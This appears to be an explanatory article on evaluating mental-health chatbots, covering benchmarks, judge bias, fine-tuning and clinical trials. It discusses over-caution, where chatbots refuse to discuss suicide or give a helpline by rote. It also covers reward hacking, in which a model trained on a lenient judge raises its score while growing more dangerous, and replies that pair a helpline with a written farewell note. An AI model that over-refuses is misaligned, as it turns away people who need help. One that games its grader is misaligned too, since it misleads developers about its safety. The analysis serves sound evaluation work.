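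The chatbots became less safe when users pushed back against their limits. Among chatbots given no special instructions, failures to keep to limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, with increases in more than 80% of the chatbots. The comparison requires a chatbot to set a limit first, so it would exclude one that gives medication advice immediately.

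Mock and colleagues ran the conversations both with and without a prompt that gave the user's age and instructed the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. Across 32,555 conversations, the prompt changed the failure rates as follows:

| Criterion | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
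| Responding to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The overall rate is the share of applicable criteria that the chatbots failed, not the share of conversations with a failure. It fell by almost half, but the failure rates in the two rows about suicide and self-harm hardly changed. The prompt worked best on emotional dependence, which it mentioned. A company that looked only at the overall rate could conclude that a paragraph of instructions had made its chatbot much safer for teenagers, even though the chatbot was about as likely as before to miss a hint about suicide.

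### Over-caution and the helpline number

A chatbot can avoid nearly every dangerous statement by refusing to talk about suicide and giving out a phone number. Someone mentioning suicidal thoughts for the first time may take this as a sign not to bring them up again. Over-caution also affects people who aren't at risk, such as a widow who says she can't imagine life without her husband and gets a crisis script instead of a conversation.

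Crisis benchmarks tend to penalise false alarms lightly. The VERA-MH rubric rates failing to provide crisis resources to someone who needs them as having a "high potential for harm", but rates a false alarm as only "suboptimal". Ranking the two errors this way is reasonable for a test about suicide, since a missed warning can lead to a death. But a developer who works only to reduce the number of harmful ratings will produce a chatbot that raises the alarm too often.

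VERA-MH can easily miss false alarms because only ten of its 100 personas have no suicide risk, which gives 20 conversations. If a chatbot wrongly raises the alarm in 2% of conversations with users who aren't at risk, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that the test will record no false alarms.

In use, the proportions are reversed. Imagine a million conversations, 2,000 of them with people at risk. A chatbot that recognises 95% of those and has the same 2% false-alarm rate would produce:

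- 0.95 × 2,000 = 1,900 correct alarms
- 0.02 × 998,000 = 19,960 false alarms

For each correct alarm, more than ten people would get an unnecessary crisis response. That may be acceptable if the response is a gentle question, but if it is a refusal, the chatbot will have needlessly turned away almost 20,000 people. A separate set of several hundred safe conversations, including grief, dark humour and crime fiction, would measure the false-alarm rate much better than 20 conversations can.

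Helpline numbers create a related problem because a program can detect one without assessing the rest of the reply. If a rubric gives points for expressing concern, providing a crisis line and encouraging professional help, a chatbot could do all three and receive full marks even if it also wrote the farewell note that a suicidal user asked for.

Transluce found that replies of this mixed kind have become more common, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). This is an improvement, because older models more often produced the harmful material with no safety message, but the person still gets the note. A rubric needs a criterion for the harmful part of the reply, and points for the helpline must not offset a failure on that criterion.

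The banners in consumer apps further complicate scoring. An app can display a crisis line next to a reply that doesn't mention one. VERA-MH scores only the text of the replies, so the chatbot would get a lower score even though the user can see the number. On a test that counts crisis resources anywhere on the screen, adding a banner would raise an app's score even if the conversation were no better.

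Simulated users could respond when a chatbot recites a crisis line's number, so that reciting it alone earns a lower score. One might say that she rang the line last week and hung up, or that she lives in a country where the number doesn't work. The judge would then check whether the chatbot asks what went wrong and suggests another way to get help, or just repeats the number.

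## Finding out whether fine-tuning helped

A developer who has fine-tuned a model needs to compare it with both its base model and the best general-purpose model available. Suppose clinicians rate a base model 3.0 out of 5, its fine-tuned version 3.6 and a leading general-purpose model 4.2. Fine-tuning improved the model, but most users would still be better off with the general-purpose one.

Which general-purpose models are available depends on the user. Vu and colleagues, for example, worked with data from German patients under terms that prohibited sending it to an outside company such as OpenAI. A clinic with similar rules should compare a fine-tuned model with the best general-purpose model it can run on its own computers.

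### Comparisons with general-purpose models

*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament between six general-purpose models and six fine-tuned for mental health. Each model had a session of 40 to 50 turns with each of 100 simulated clients. The clients followed a script that tested particular skills at set points. For example, a client might say they wish they could speak to their dead father, which gives the model an opening to use the empty-chair technique, in which the client talks to a chair as if the father were sitting in it.

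The judge, DeepSeek-R1, compared two models' sessions with the same client and picked a winner on each of twelve dimensions, such as empathy, crisis response and memory. The researchers paired the models using a Swiss system, as chess tournaments do, with four rounds in which each model met an opponent with a similar record. This took 24 matches, while matching every model with every other would have taken 66.

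The order of presentation also strongly affected the judge's choices. Even when the judge saw every pair in both orders, the model in one position won 56.8% of the time and the model in the other won 37.5%. The researchers then split the sessions into stages and alternated which model's stage came first, which brought the figures to 47.4% and 46.0%.

Finally, they turned the wins into Elo ratings, which also come from chess. If two models have ratings r_A and r_B, the probability that A wins is

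$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_A - r_B)/400}}$$

and the fitting procedure looks for the ratings that make the actual results most probable. The table shows seven of the twelve models:

| Model | Type | Overall Elo | Battles won | Empathy Elo | Crisis Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 143 | 82.3% | 131 | 171 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 138 | 75.5% | 163 | 116 |
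| Claude Opus 4.5 | General-purpose | 134 | 75.0% | 144 | 144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 104 | 50.4% | 98 | 106 |
| PsyLLM | Fine-tuned | 90 | 46.2% | 139 | 74 |
| SoulChat2.0 | Fine-tuned | 89 | 45.6% | 86 | 82 |
| EmoLLM V3.0 | Fine-tuned | 44 | 4.8% | 10 | 57 |

The general-purpose models took the first six places. PsyLLM was the only fine-tuned model that was competitive on empathy, where it came fourth, ahead of GPT-5.2. The other five had lower empathy ratings than every general-purpose model, although Chen and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models as competitive on that dimension.

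The ratings are useful for ranking the models but not for measuring the gaps between them. By the rating formula, GPT-5.2's 99-point lead means it should beat EmoLLM 64% of the time. But EmoLLM won fewer than 5% of its battles, mostly against other weak models, and ratings that fitted such results would be several hundred points apart. The fitting procedure may have stopped too early.

Two experienced counsellors checked some of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly when one model came from the top six and the other from the bottom six (kappa 0.96 and 1.00), but much less when both came from the top six (about 0.57), although the counsellors agreed well with each other (0.85). The gap between general-purpose and fine-tuned models is therefore much better supported than the ranking within the top six.

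The gap was also large in an earlier Chinese study of crisis messages, *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected roughly 600 real messages about suicide, self-harm or despair. A reply earned one point for each of five things: showing empathy, offering a way to manage emotions, exploring the person's concerns, asking about risk, and pointing to outside help. DeepSeek averaged 3.86 out of 5 and GPT-4o 3.25, while EmoLLM averaged 1.26 and SoulChat 1.25.

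EmoLLM's replies averaged 44 Chinese characters and SoulChat's 75, which left little room to do five different things. Fewer than 7% of each model's replies included a question about risk, and none of EmoLLM's suggested outside help. But 81% of EmoLLM's replies explored the person's concerns, compared with 19% of GPT-4o's. EmoLLM had apparently learned to reply with a short question and wait for the answer. This is a reasonable way to counsel, but it scores badly when the conversation ends after one reply.

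Cai and colleagues justify testing a single reply by arguing that it may be the only chance to keep someone safe. That is a good reason to expect a model to ask about suicide in its first reply, but a weaker reason to expect that reply to cover everything. Giving each model five exchanges and counting what it covered by the end would show how much of the difference between models is style.

The judge was GPT-4o, one of the four models in the test, and its scores were sometimes too high. In one example, DeepSeek told a 13-year-old who was harming herself that the signs were serious and that she should see a professional. GPT-4o gave the reply the point for assessing risk, although the rubric requires a question about self-harm, suicide or violence. This leniency can't explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek and GPT-4o would still average at least 2.86 and 2.25 if every one of their replies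 lost the risk point.

Xiong and colleagues found a similar but less uniform pattern in TrustMH-Bench in 2026. F1 here is an average over the categories, and GPT-4.1 judged the emotional support:

| Model | Type of crisis (F1) | Severity of suicide risk (F1) | Emotional support (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.48 | 4.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 4.59 |
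| Meditron3-70B (medical) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 3.55 |
| PsycoLLM | 0.62 | 0.25 | 3.23 |
| MentaLLaMA | 0.58 | 0.23 | 3.49 |
| SoulChat2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 3.14 |

The fine-tuned models were clearly worse at judging how severe a suicide risk was. But Meditron3-70B was better than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the type of crisis, so the usual ranking doesn't hold for every task.

The fine-tuned models also handled messy input better when offering support. When Xiong and colleagues added typing errors, missing words and irrelevant text to the messages, Claude's support score fell from 4.59 to 1.92, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell more gradually. Their scores were lower to begin with and had less room to fall, but the finding deserves a follow-up because people in distress don't always type carefully. The advantage didn't extend to classification, where the accuracy of Simpsybot,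 another counselling model, fell from 0.50 to 0.21.

Some developers hope to fill gaps in a model's knowledge with retrieval, where a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Reasoning Over Recall*, Al Kafi, Moni and Banshal (2026) gave four small models the same retrieved counselling exchanges and 50 test messages. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-Mini scored 3.72 and 3.50 out of 5 for empathy. MentalHealthBot and TherapyBot, which are about twice the size and fine-tuned for mental health, scored 3.26 and 3.24.

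The judge was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from the same family as the top-scoring model, but three students who rated the replies ranked the models in the same order. Al Kafi and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning matters more in such systems than training on mental-health text. Their test can't establish this, because both fine-tuned models were built on LLaMA-2, which is older than the general-purpose models that outscored them. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 might have scored 2.5, in which case the fine-tuning helped a great deal.

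### Comparisons with the base model

Hardly any of the comparisons above include the base models from which the fine-tuned models were made, so they leave open whether fine-tuning helped. In *MentalChat16K*, Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by fine-tuning seven base models on 9,775 question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-3.5, on 6,338 pairs drawn from real sessions between health coaches and people caring for a dying relative, and on both sets together. A small model had rewritten the real sessions as single exchanges.

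The models then answered 200 questions from Reddit and a mental-health forum. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro scored the answers from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, including active listening and safety. A postdoctoral researcher and three master's students ranked the answers to 50 of the questions, with 1 as the best of seven. These are the results for training on GPT-3.5's text:

| Base model | Judges' score before | After | Human rank before | After |
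|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 4.02 | 7.87 | 4.45 | 3.65 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 5.55 | 8.04 | 6.25 | 1.55 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 6.32 | 7.92 | 5.15 | 1.90 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6.74 | 8.03 | 5.60 | 1.90 |
| Vicuna | 7.20 | 7.85 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| Zephyr | 7.63 | 7.89 | 4.20 | 2.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7.99 | 8.04 | 3.20 | 2.35 |

Fine-tuning raised the judges' score for every model, and the human raters preferred the trained version of every model except Vicuna. This is evidence that fine-tuning helped, although none of the raters was a clinician and all the models are now old.

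The size of the gain mostly reflects each model's starting score. After training, all seven models scored between 7.85 and 8.04. LLaMA2 gained almost four points, but it appears to be the base version, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions and may continue a question instead of answering it. Much of its gain could come from learning to answer questions, and training on questions unrelated to mental health might have produced some of it. Mistral-Instruct could already answer questions and gained only 0.05 points.

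Vu and colleagues started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, so their comparison avoids this problem. They took the questionnaire results and background details of 2,090 people, some with depression and some without, and turned the numbers into plain English. One language model then played the client and another the therapist in simulated conversations. The researchers repeated this with seven models and fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct separately on each set of conversations.

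Fine-tuning raised some scores and lowered others. On CBT-Bench, a test of cognitive behavioural therapy, the base model had an F1 of 0.69 for recognising a client's main core belief (such as "I am unlovable"), while the fine-tuned versions ranged from 0.67 to 0.74. For sorting beliefs into 19 finer categories, F1 fell from 0.43 to between 0.31 and 0.37. All seven fine-tuned versions also scored lower than the base model on CounselingBench, a counselling exam, at 0.42 to 0.51 compared with 0.54.

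In a blind comparison using the difficult questions from CounselBench-Adv, therapists nevertheless chose the fine-tuned model's replies over those of the original Llama3-8B-Instruct more often than the reverse. They also preferred it to a version of the same base model that Vu and colleagues had trained on real sessions rewritten by GPT-4, though there were many ties. The comparison involved only three therapists and single replies, so the result is far from conclusive, but it is the best evidence here that fine-tuning can improve counselling skill while exam scores fall.

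Other direct comparisons are less favourable to fine-tuning. In PsyEval, MentaLLaMA did much worse than LLaMA2 on the crisis questions, and in CARE-Bench the fine-tuned CPsyCounX only tied with LLaMA3-8B on the alliance scale.

### Other explanations for a difference

Size alone can produce differences as large as those between fine-tuned and general-purpose models. TrustMH-Bench includes two versions of the medical model Meditron3, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion:

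| Test | Meditron3-8B | Meditron3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric exam questions | 40.8% | 53.7% |
| Recognising emotions and their causes | 25.5% | 49.0% |
| Type of crisis (F1) | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Depression level, correlation with human ratings | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Emotional support (0–5) | 3.54 | 3.55 |

The larger model did better on knowledge and crisis recognition, but it was no better at offering support and was worse at ranking the severity of depression. If a small counselling model does worse than GPT-5.1 on exam questions, the main reason may be its size. Its weaker emotional support is harder to explain by size.

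Long inputs can also put a model at a disadvantage that has little to do with its clinical training. The tournament's sessions of 40 to 50 turns are hard for a model fine-tuned on single exchanges, because its fine-tuning never required it to use something a client said half an hour earlier. Long patient records are difficult even for large models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PsychBench*, tested 16 models on 300 real psychiatric cases and found that the models often missed important symptoms when the patient's history was complicated. The researchers examined the effects of input length, prompt design, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning separately. A developer should do the same before attributing a gain to fine-tuning.

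The prompt can affect a model's score as much as the training does. In the MentalChat16K results, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct scored 5.55 before fine-tuning, while the base model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 6.74. A model trained to follow instructions should normally do better than its base version. The test prompt may have lacked the special formatting used in the Instruct model's training. If so, fine-tuning on the test's format would correct the mismatch, and the higher score could be mistaken for a gain in counselling skill.

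A developer can control for reply length by running the comparison twice, once with no length limit and once with the same limit for both models. If the fine-tuned model wins only when it writes much longer replies, users may not find it more helpful.

The choice of judge can even decide whether fine-tuning appears to help or hurt. These are the average scores for Mistral-Instruct over the seven criteria:

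| Version of Mistral-Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.94 | 8.04 | 3.20 |
| Trained on real sessions | 7.42 | 8.11 | 2.55 |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's text | 8.10 | 7.97 | 2.35 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored the model lower after training on real sessions and higher after training on text from GPT-3.5. Gemini Pro did the opposite, though the differences were very small. Both judges scored the other six models higher after either kind of training. But for all seven, GPT-4 Turbo gave the higher score to the version trained on GPT-3.5's text, and Gemini Pro to the version trained on real sessions. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favors language like that of its own model family, so they added Gemini as a second judge. The human raters preferred both trained versions to the base, but a developer who relied on GPT-4 alone would have rejected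 the real sessions as training data.

### What narrow training can break

A language model uses the same parameters for many tasks. Each step of fine-tuning changes them to make the counselling answers in the training data more probable, and the basic training objective does not reward the model for keeping its other abilities. Skills that the training dialogues don't require can therefore get worse, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

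The lower exam scores of Vu and colleagues' models fit this explanation. The researchers call the drop in the models' scores for sorting beliefs a deliberate trade-off, because the models learned to put the relationship with the client first and not to raise deep beliefs too early. But the CBT-Bench task is to classify beliefs, not to talk with a client, so this caution shouldn't lower the score. Forgetting, or a weaker grasp of the test's instructions, seems more likely.

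The content of the training conversations may have mattered less than their form. When the researchers left out the questionnaires and generated new conversations from background details alone, five of the seven models scored slightly higher on CounselingBench, one scored the same or better depending on the measure, and only one did clearly worse. This is a useful control because it changes the clinical information but not the style of training.

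Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. SoulChat2 and Simpsybot refused only about 70% of the prompts that Xiong and colleagues had designed to trick models into harmful answers, a much lower rate than most of the other models tested. We can't tell whether fine-tuning caused this, because the benchmark doesn't include their base models. A developer who has the base model can find out in an afternoon by running the same prompts on both models.

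There are several ways to limit the damage. Developers can mix general conversations into the training data, or train a small added module and leave the rest alone. (Xu and colleagues trained only about 2% as many parameters as the full model has.) When they train with rewards, they can add a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{KL}(P_\phi \,\|\, P_{base})$$

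R is the reward for a reply, and D_KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the base model, so it forgets less but also learns less.

### Training a model on the score itself

Chen and colleagues used such a penalty when they turned their tournament into a training method. They first trained a reward model, which gives a reply a number, to score the winners of past battles above the losers. A copy of Qwen3-8B then wrote several replies to each client message, and the reward model scored them. Training made a reply more or less probable according to its advantage,

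$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is the reply's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. If four replies score 2, 3, 3 and 4, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The model learns to write more like the fourth reply and less like the first, even if all four are poor.

With 100 new clients, the trained model beat its base in 59.5% of battles, lost 26.0% and tied 14.5%. It improved on nine dimensions and got worse on three: crisis response, suggestions and ethics. Chen and colleagues explain that general-purpose models tend to give direct advice, which training for counselling may reduce. They still consider the result effective for therapy. Their explanation may justify fewer suggestions, but a developer shouldn't accept a worse crisis response in exchange for more empathy.

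Some of the gains also need careful interpretation. The largest was in diversity, where the trained model won 92% of the time and the base model 4%. The researchers measured diversity with distinct-n, which a model can raise by varying its wording without counselling any better. For empathy, they report win rates of 82% and 31%, which add up to more than 100% and so can't both be shares of the same comparisons.

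The two counsellors had checked verdicts on the original twelve models, but not on the trained one. The trained model's reward came from DeepSeek-R1's verdicts. If DeepSeek-R1 also judged the final battles, as it had the tournament, the model may have learned to match DeepSeek-R1's biases as well as to counsel better. Testing with new clients guards against memorised conversations but doesn't remove the effect of those biases.

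We can estimate how much of a gain in a judge's score should carry over to human ratings. TherapyGym's judge, for example, had an average correlation of 0.56 with human raters on therapy skills. If the relationship is roughly linear, replies that score one standard deviation higher with that judge should score only about 0.56 standard deviations higher with people:

$$\Delta_{human} \approx \rho \times \Delta_{judge} = 0.56 \times 1 = 0.56$$

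This estimate is optimistic for a model trained on the judge's scores. Researchers measure such correlations on ordinary replies, but training pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, including replies that the judge overrates because of its known leniency.

A model trained on GPT-4o's scores from the Chinese crisis study, for example, could learn that calling self-harm a serious sign earns the point for assessing risk. It might then stop asking about suicide, which is harder to do well, and its replies would become more dangerous while its score for assessing risk rose.

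Developers should have clinicians rate a few dozen replies at regular points during training, and have a second judge that isn't used for the reward rate the same replies. If the score from the judge used for the reward keeps rising after the clinicians' ratings have levelled off, the model is learning to raise that score without improving its replies, and the developer should go back to an earlier version.

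### A worked before-and-after test

A team that has fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model on counselling dialogues should compare the result with the exact version it started from, not with the raw model or a newer release. Both models should receive the same prompts in the format they were trained on, with the same context window and reply-length limit. The team should also test the original chat model with a well-written counselling prompt, since a paragraph of instructions may achieve most of what the fine-tuning did.

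The test messages should come from a different source than the training data, and nobody should have used them to choose between earlier versions. The team should also train the model two or three times, with the examples in a different random order each time. If one run is much better than the others, the improvement may be luck.

Clinicians then read both replies to each message side by side, in random order and without knowing which model wrote each one. They choose the better one or declare a tie. With three clinicians per pair, the majority decides.

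Pairing makes the test more sensitive because some messages are harder than others for every model. If two models' scores have standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2 and a correlation ρ across n items, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}}$$

In PsychBench, GPT-4 scored 56.1% on the main diagnosis and GLM-4 53.1%, each with a standard deviation of about 41 points over the 300 cases. If we ignore the pairing (ρ = 0), the margin of error for this 3-point difference is about 6.5 points. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.6, it would be about 4 points. Even a paired test couldn't separate these two models, then, but it could detect a somewhat larger difference.

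For blind choices, the team needs to know how many pairs to collect. Let p be the share of decided pairs (those without a tie) that the fine-tuned model would win in the long run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decided pairs must be about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

In PsychePass, 14.5% of the before-and-after battles were ties, so the last column allows for 15%:

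| True share of decided pairs won | Decided pairs needed | Total pairs with 15% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 56 |
| 60% | 194 | 229 |
| 55% | 783 | 922 |

The trained model in PsychePass won about 70% of its decided battles, and a few dozen messages would be enough to detect an effect that large. A team that expects a 60% win rate needs 229 messages. CounselBench's raters took about four minutes per reply. At that pace, three clinicians would need around 92 hours in total to assess both replies to all 229 messages. The team can repeat the test with the best available general-purpose model in place of the base model to find out whether anyone should choose the fine-tuned model over it.

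Safety needs its own test because a model can win most of the comparisons and still handle crises worse, as the one in PsychePass did. Suppose the base model fails to ask about suicide in 5% of conversations with simulated users at risk, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 10%. With the same significance level and an 80% chance of success, it needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

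independent conversations with each model. Before it sees any results, the team should write down how large an increase in failures would stop the release, however many clinicians prefer the new model's replies.

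## Testing the effect on people who use the chatbot

Clinicians may prefer a fine-tuned model to its base model even if neither helps the people who use it. Testing whether a chatbot helps requires a trial, in which researchers give it to some people, withhold it from others and follow both groups. A trial can also show how many people stop using the chatbot, whether some come to depend on it, and how many have an adverse event. An adverse event is any harm that occurs during the study, such as a suicide attempt, whether or not the chatbot caused it.

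### Measuring a change in symptoms

Trials often measure depression with the PHQ-9, which asks about the past two weeks. Someone who rates low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep and tiredness 2 out of 3, and the other five symptoms 1, scores 13, which is in the moderate range.

Suppose a trial produces these average scores:

| | At the start | After four weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 16 | 10 | −6 |
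| Waiting list | 16 | 13 | −3 |

Users' symptoms fell by 38%, but the chatbot accounts for only about half of that, because people on the waiting list improved by 3 points without it. People tend to join trials when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt somewhat better a month later anyway. The developer could truthfully announce the 38% fall, but the figure would overstate the chatbot's effect.

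The effect size (here Cohen's d) leaves out this shared improvement, because it compares the two groups at the end. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, then

$$d = \frac{13 - 10}{5} = 0.6$$

Dividing the difference in mean scores by the standard deviation lets researchers compare trials that used different questionnaires. By a common convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

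An effect size also depends on what the comparison group received. A waiting list is easy to beat, because the chatbot's users also benefit from getting attention and expecting to improve, and people who are waiting may put off looking for other help. If the comparison group uses another app, its members also get attention and expect to improve, so the difference between the groups is closer to the effect of the chatbot itself. Comparing the chatbot with a therapist tests whether it could replace one, but if the two do equally well, researchers still need a waiting-list group to show that either helped.

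### Therabot

The best-known trial of a fine-tuned system is Dartmouth's trial of Therabot, which Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (NEJM AI, March 2025). The researchers used Meta advertisements to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot's users got daily prompts for four weeks, then kept access for another four weeks without prompts. Dartmouth College paid for the work.

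Symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. The effect sizes, which *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* gives as 0.63 to 0.90, are more informative but imprecise. If the three conditions were equally common, each comparison involved about 35 people per group, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.5 either way.

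Ninety-five percent of those with access to Therabot tried it, and they averaged 260 messages and about six hours of use over the study. Their ratings of the therapeutic alliance with it were similar to those that patients give human therapists.

Dartmouth quotes Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, as saying the results are comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no therapist group, so his claim rests on comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have differed in many ways. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active comparison group and another that compares Therabot with the same amount of in-person therapy.

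Staff monitored all messages in the trial in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The results therefore apply to Therabot with clinicians watching, and an app that sends the same replies without them could be more dangerous. The 15 interventions don't show that Therabot made anyone suicidal, because people on the waiting list may have had such thoughts just as often, but nobody was reading their messages.

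A trial with 106 users is also too small to rule out rare harms. It would have a 90% chance of missing a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

### Trials since Therabot

Slingshot AI's Ash has many more users than Therabot but weaker evidence of benefit. The ten-week study by Hull and colleagues had no comparison group. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* points out that 36.4% of the participants were taking psychiatric medication and 23.9% were in therapy, either of which could explain an improvement. Half of the participants improved little or not at all. Depression fell more among participants who used Ash on more days, but people who feel no benefit are likely to stop using an app, so this doesn't show that more use helps.

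In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026) followed Ash users for four weeks and measured everyday functioning instead of symptoms. They also checked for inflated self-perception, a possible harm of constant praise that few studies have monitored. But they too had no comparison group and measured only change within the same people.

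Slingshot has a financial interest in both studies. Van Swearingen and Hull list the company as an affiliation. In its slides for a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meeting where Hull spoke, Slingshot AI disclosed that it supported the research and that the speaker had a salary and equity.

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026, describes a larger randomised trial. Anat Shoshani and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students to a conversational AI, group therapy or a waiting list. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that after 12 weeks the AI group's anxiety had fallen by 2.17 points more than the therapy group's and 2.15 points more than the waiting list's.

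Those two numbers are almost the same, so group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Because group therapy apparently didn't work for anxiety in this trial, the AI's better result is weak evidence that it could replace effective therapy. Its advantage over the waiting list is better supported, with a 95% interval of 1.65 to 2.65 points. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, reports that the researchers consider the AI best suited as an addition to care or an early intervention.

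Longer trials have had mixed results. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, tested an AI-powered app in a randomised trial of 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. Over six months, access to the app improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, with no evidence of harm. Women with access also slept better and missed less work. They were more likely to seek traditional therapy, though this explained less than half of the gain. App use was high in the first month and then declined, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI mental health therapists* (2026).

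In a trial with new and expectant mothers, access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year, according to Yesil Science's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026). Shroff (2026) notes in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* that about one in eight women has depressive symptoms around pregnancy and birth. If the trial enrolled women whether or not they had symptoms, most of them had little room to improve.

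The average effect across chatbot trials is smaller than Therabot's. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 39 randomised trials, published by Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues in March 2026, which found an average effect of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. With a standard deviation of 5, an effect of 0.31 is about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9. These averages may be too high, because 35 of the 39 trials had a high risk of bias and there were signs that trials with disappointing results on depression had gone unpublished.

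The benefit for anxiety is less certain. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, found an effect of 0.40 on depression but almost none on anxiety (0.03, with an interval that includes zero). Such averages can include older, scripted chatbots as well as language models. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* separated the two kinds in December 2025 and found too few studies of language models to show that they worked.

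### Where the 16% figure comes from

Articles about this field often say that only 16% of chatbots based on language models have undergone rigorous clinical testing. SmarterArticles traces the figure's recent spread to an April 2026 paper, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, which cites it from an earlier review.

In that review, published in World Psychiatry in 2025, Hua and colleagues sorted 160 chatbot studies from 2020 to 2024 into three levels. Bench testing checks whether the system works technically, pilot testing whether people will use it, and efficacy testing whether their symptoms improve. Of the language model studies, 16% tested efficacy and 77% were still in early validation. Of all 160 studies, which included scripted chatbots, 47% tested efficacy.

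The 16% is a share of published studies, not of chatbots, so a product with ten studies is counted ten times and a popular app that nobody has studied is left out. It also doesn't mean that 16% of chatbots work, because it includes efficacy studies whatever their results. Because the review stops at 2024, it omits the Therabot trial and later studies.

A second review, *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, found an even lower share. Of its 55 papers on language models in mental health care, only 4 (7%) assessed effects on treatment, and two of those included diagnosed patients. But 14 of the 55 were reviews, surveys or opinion pieces, which would not normally test a treatment. Without them, the share is 4 of 41, or about 10%.

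### What is known about harm

Research on harm has even less evidence from users. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in npj Digital Medicine in August, collected 119 papers:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 36 |
| Conceptual work on possible harms | 32 |
| Use for mental-health support | 29 |
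| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 |

The 32 conceptual papers describe 22 types of harm, from false information and flattery to the sudden loss of a chatbot that someone depends on. These papers contain arguments rather than measurements, so the list is useful for deciding what to monitor in a trial, but it doesn't show that all 22 harms happen, or how often.

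Of the 29 papers on mental-health support, 18 were benchmark or vignette studies, in which researchers send a chatbot invented messages and assess its replies. Diel and colleagues conclude that chatbots can respond badly to people at high risk, but that the causal link between bad replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched". Some users may follow dangerous advice, and others may ignore it.

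Studies of dependence show why a comparison group matters here too. People who depend on chatbots tend to be lonelier and more depressed, but the loneliness may have come first. One study in the review followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, while dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomised trial with 981 people, the type of use that researchers assigned had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. (Diel and colleagues also write that they found no randomised trials, which contradicts their own description of this one.)

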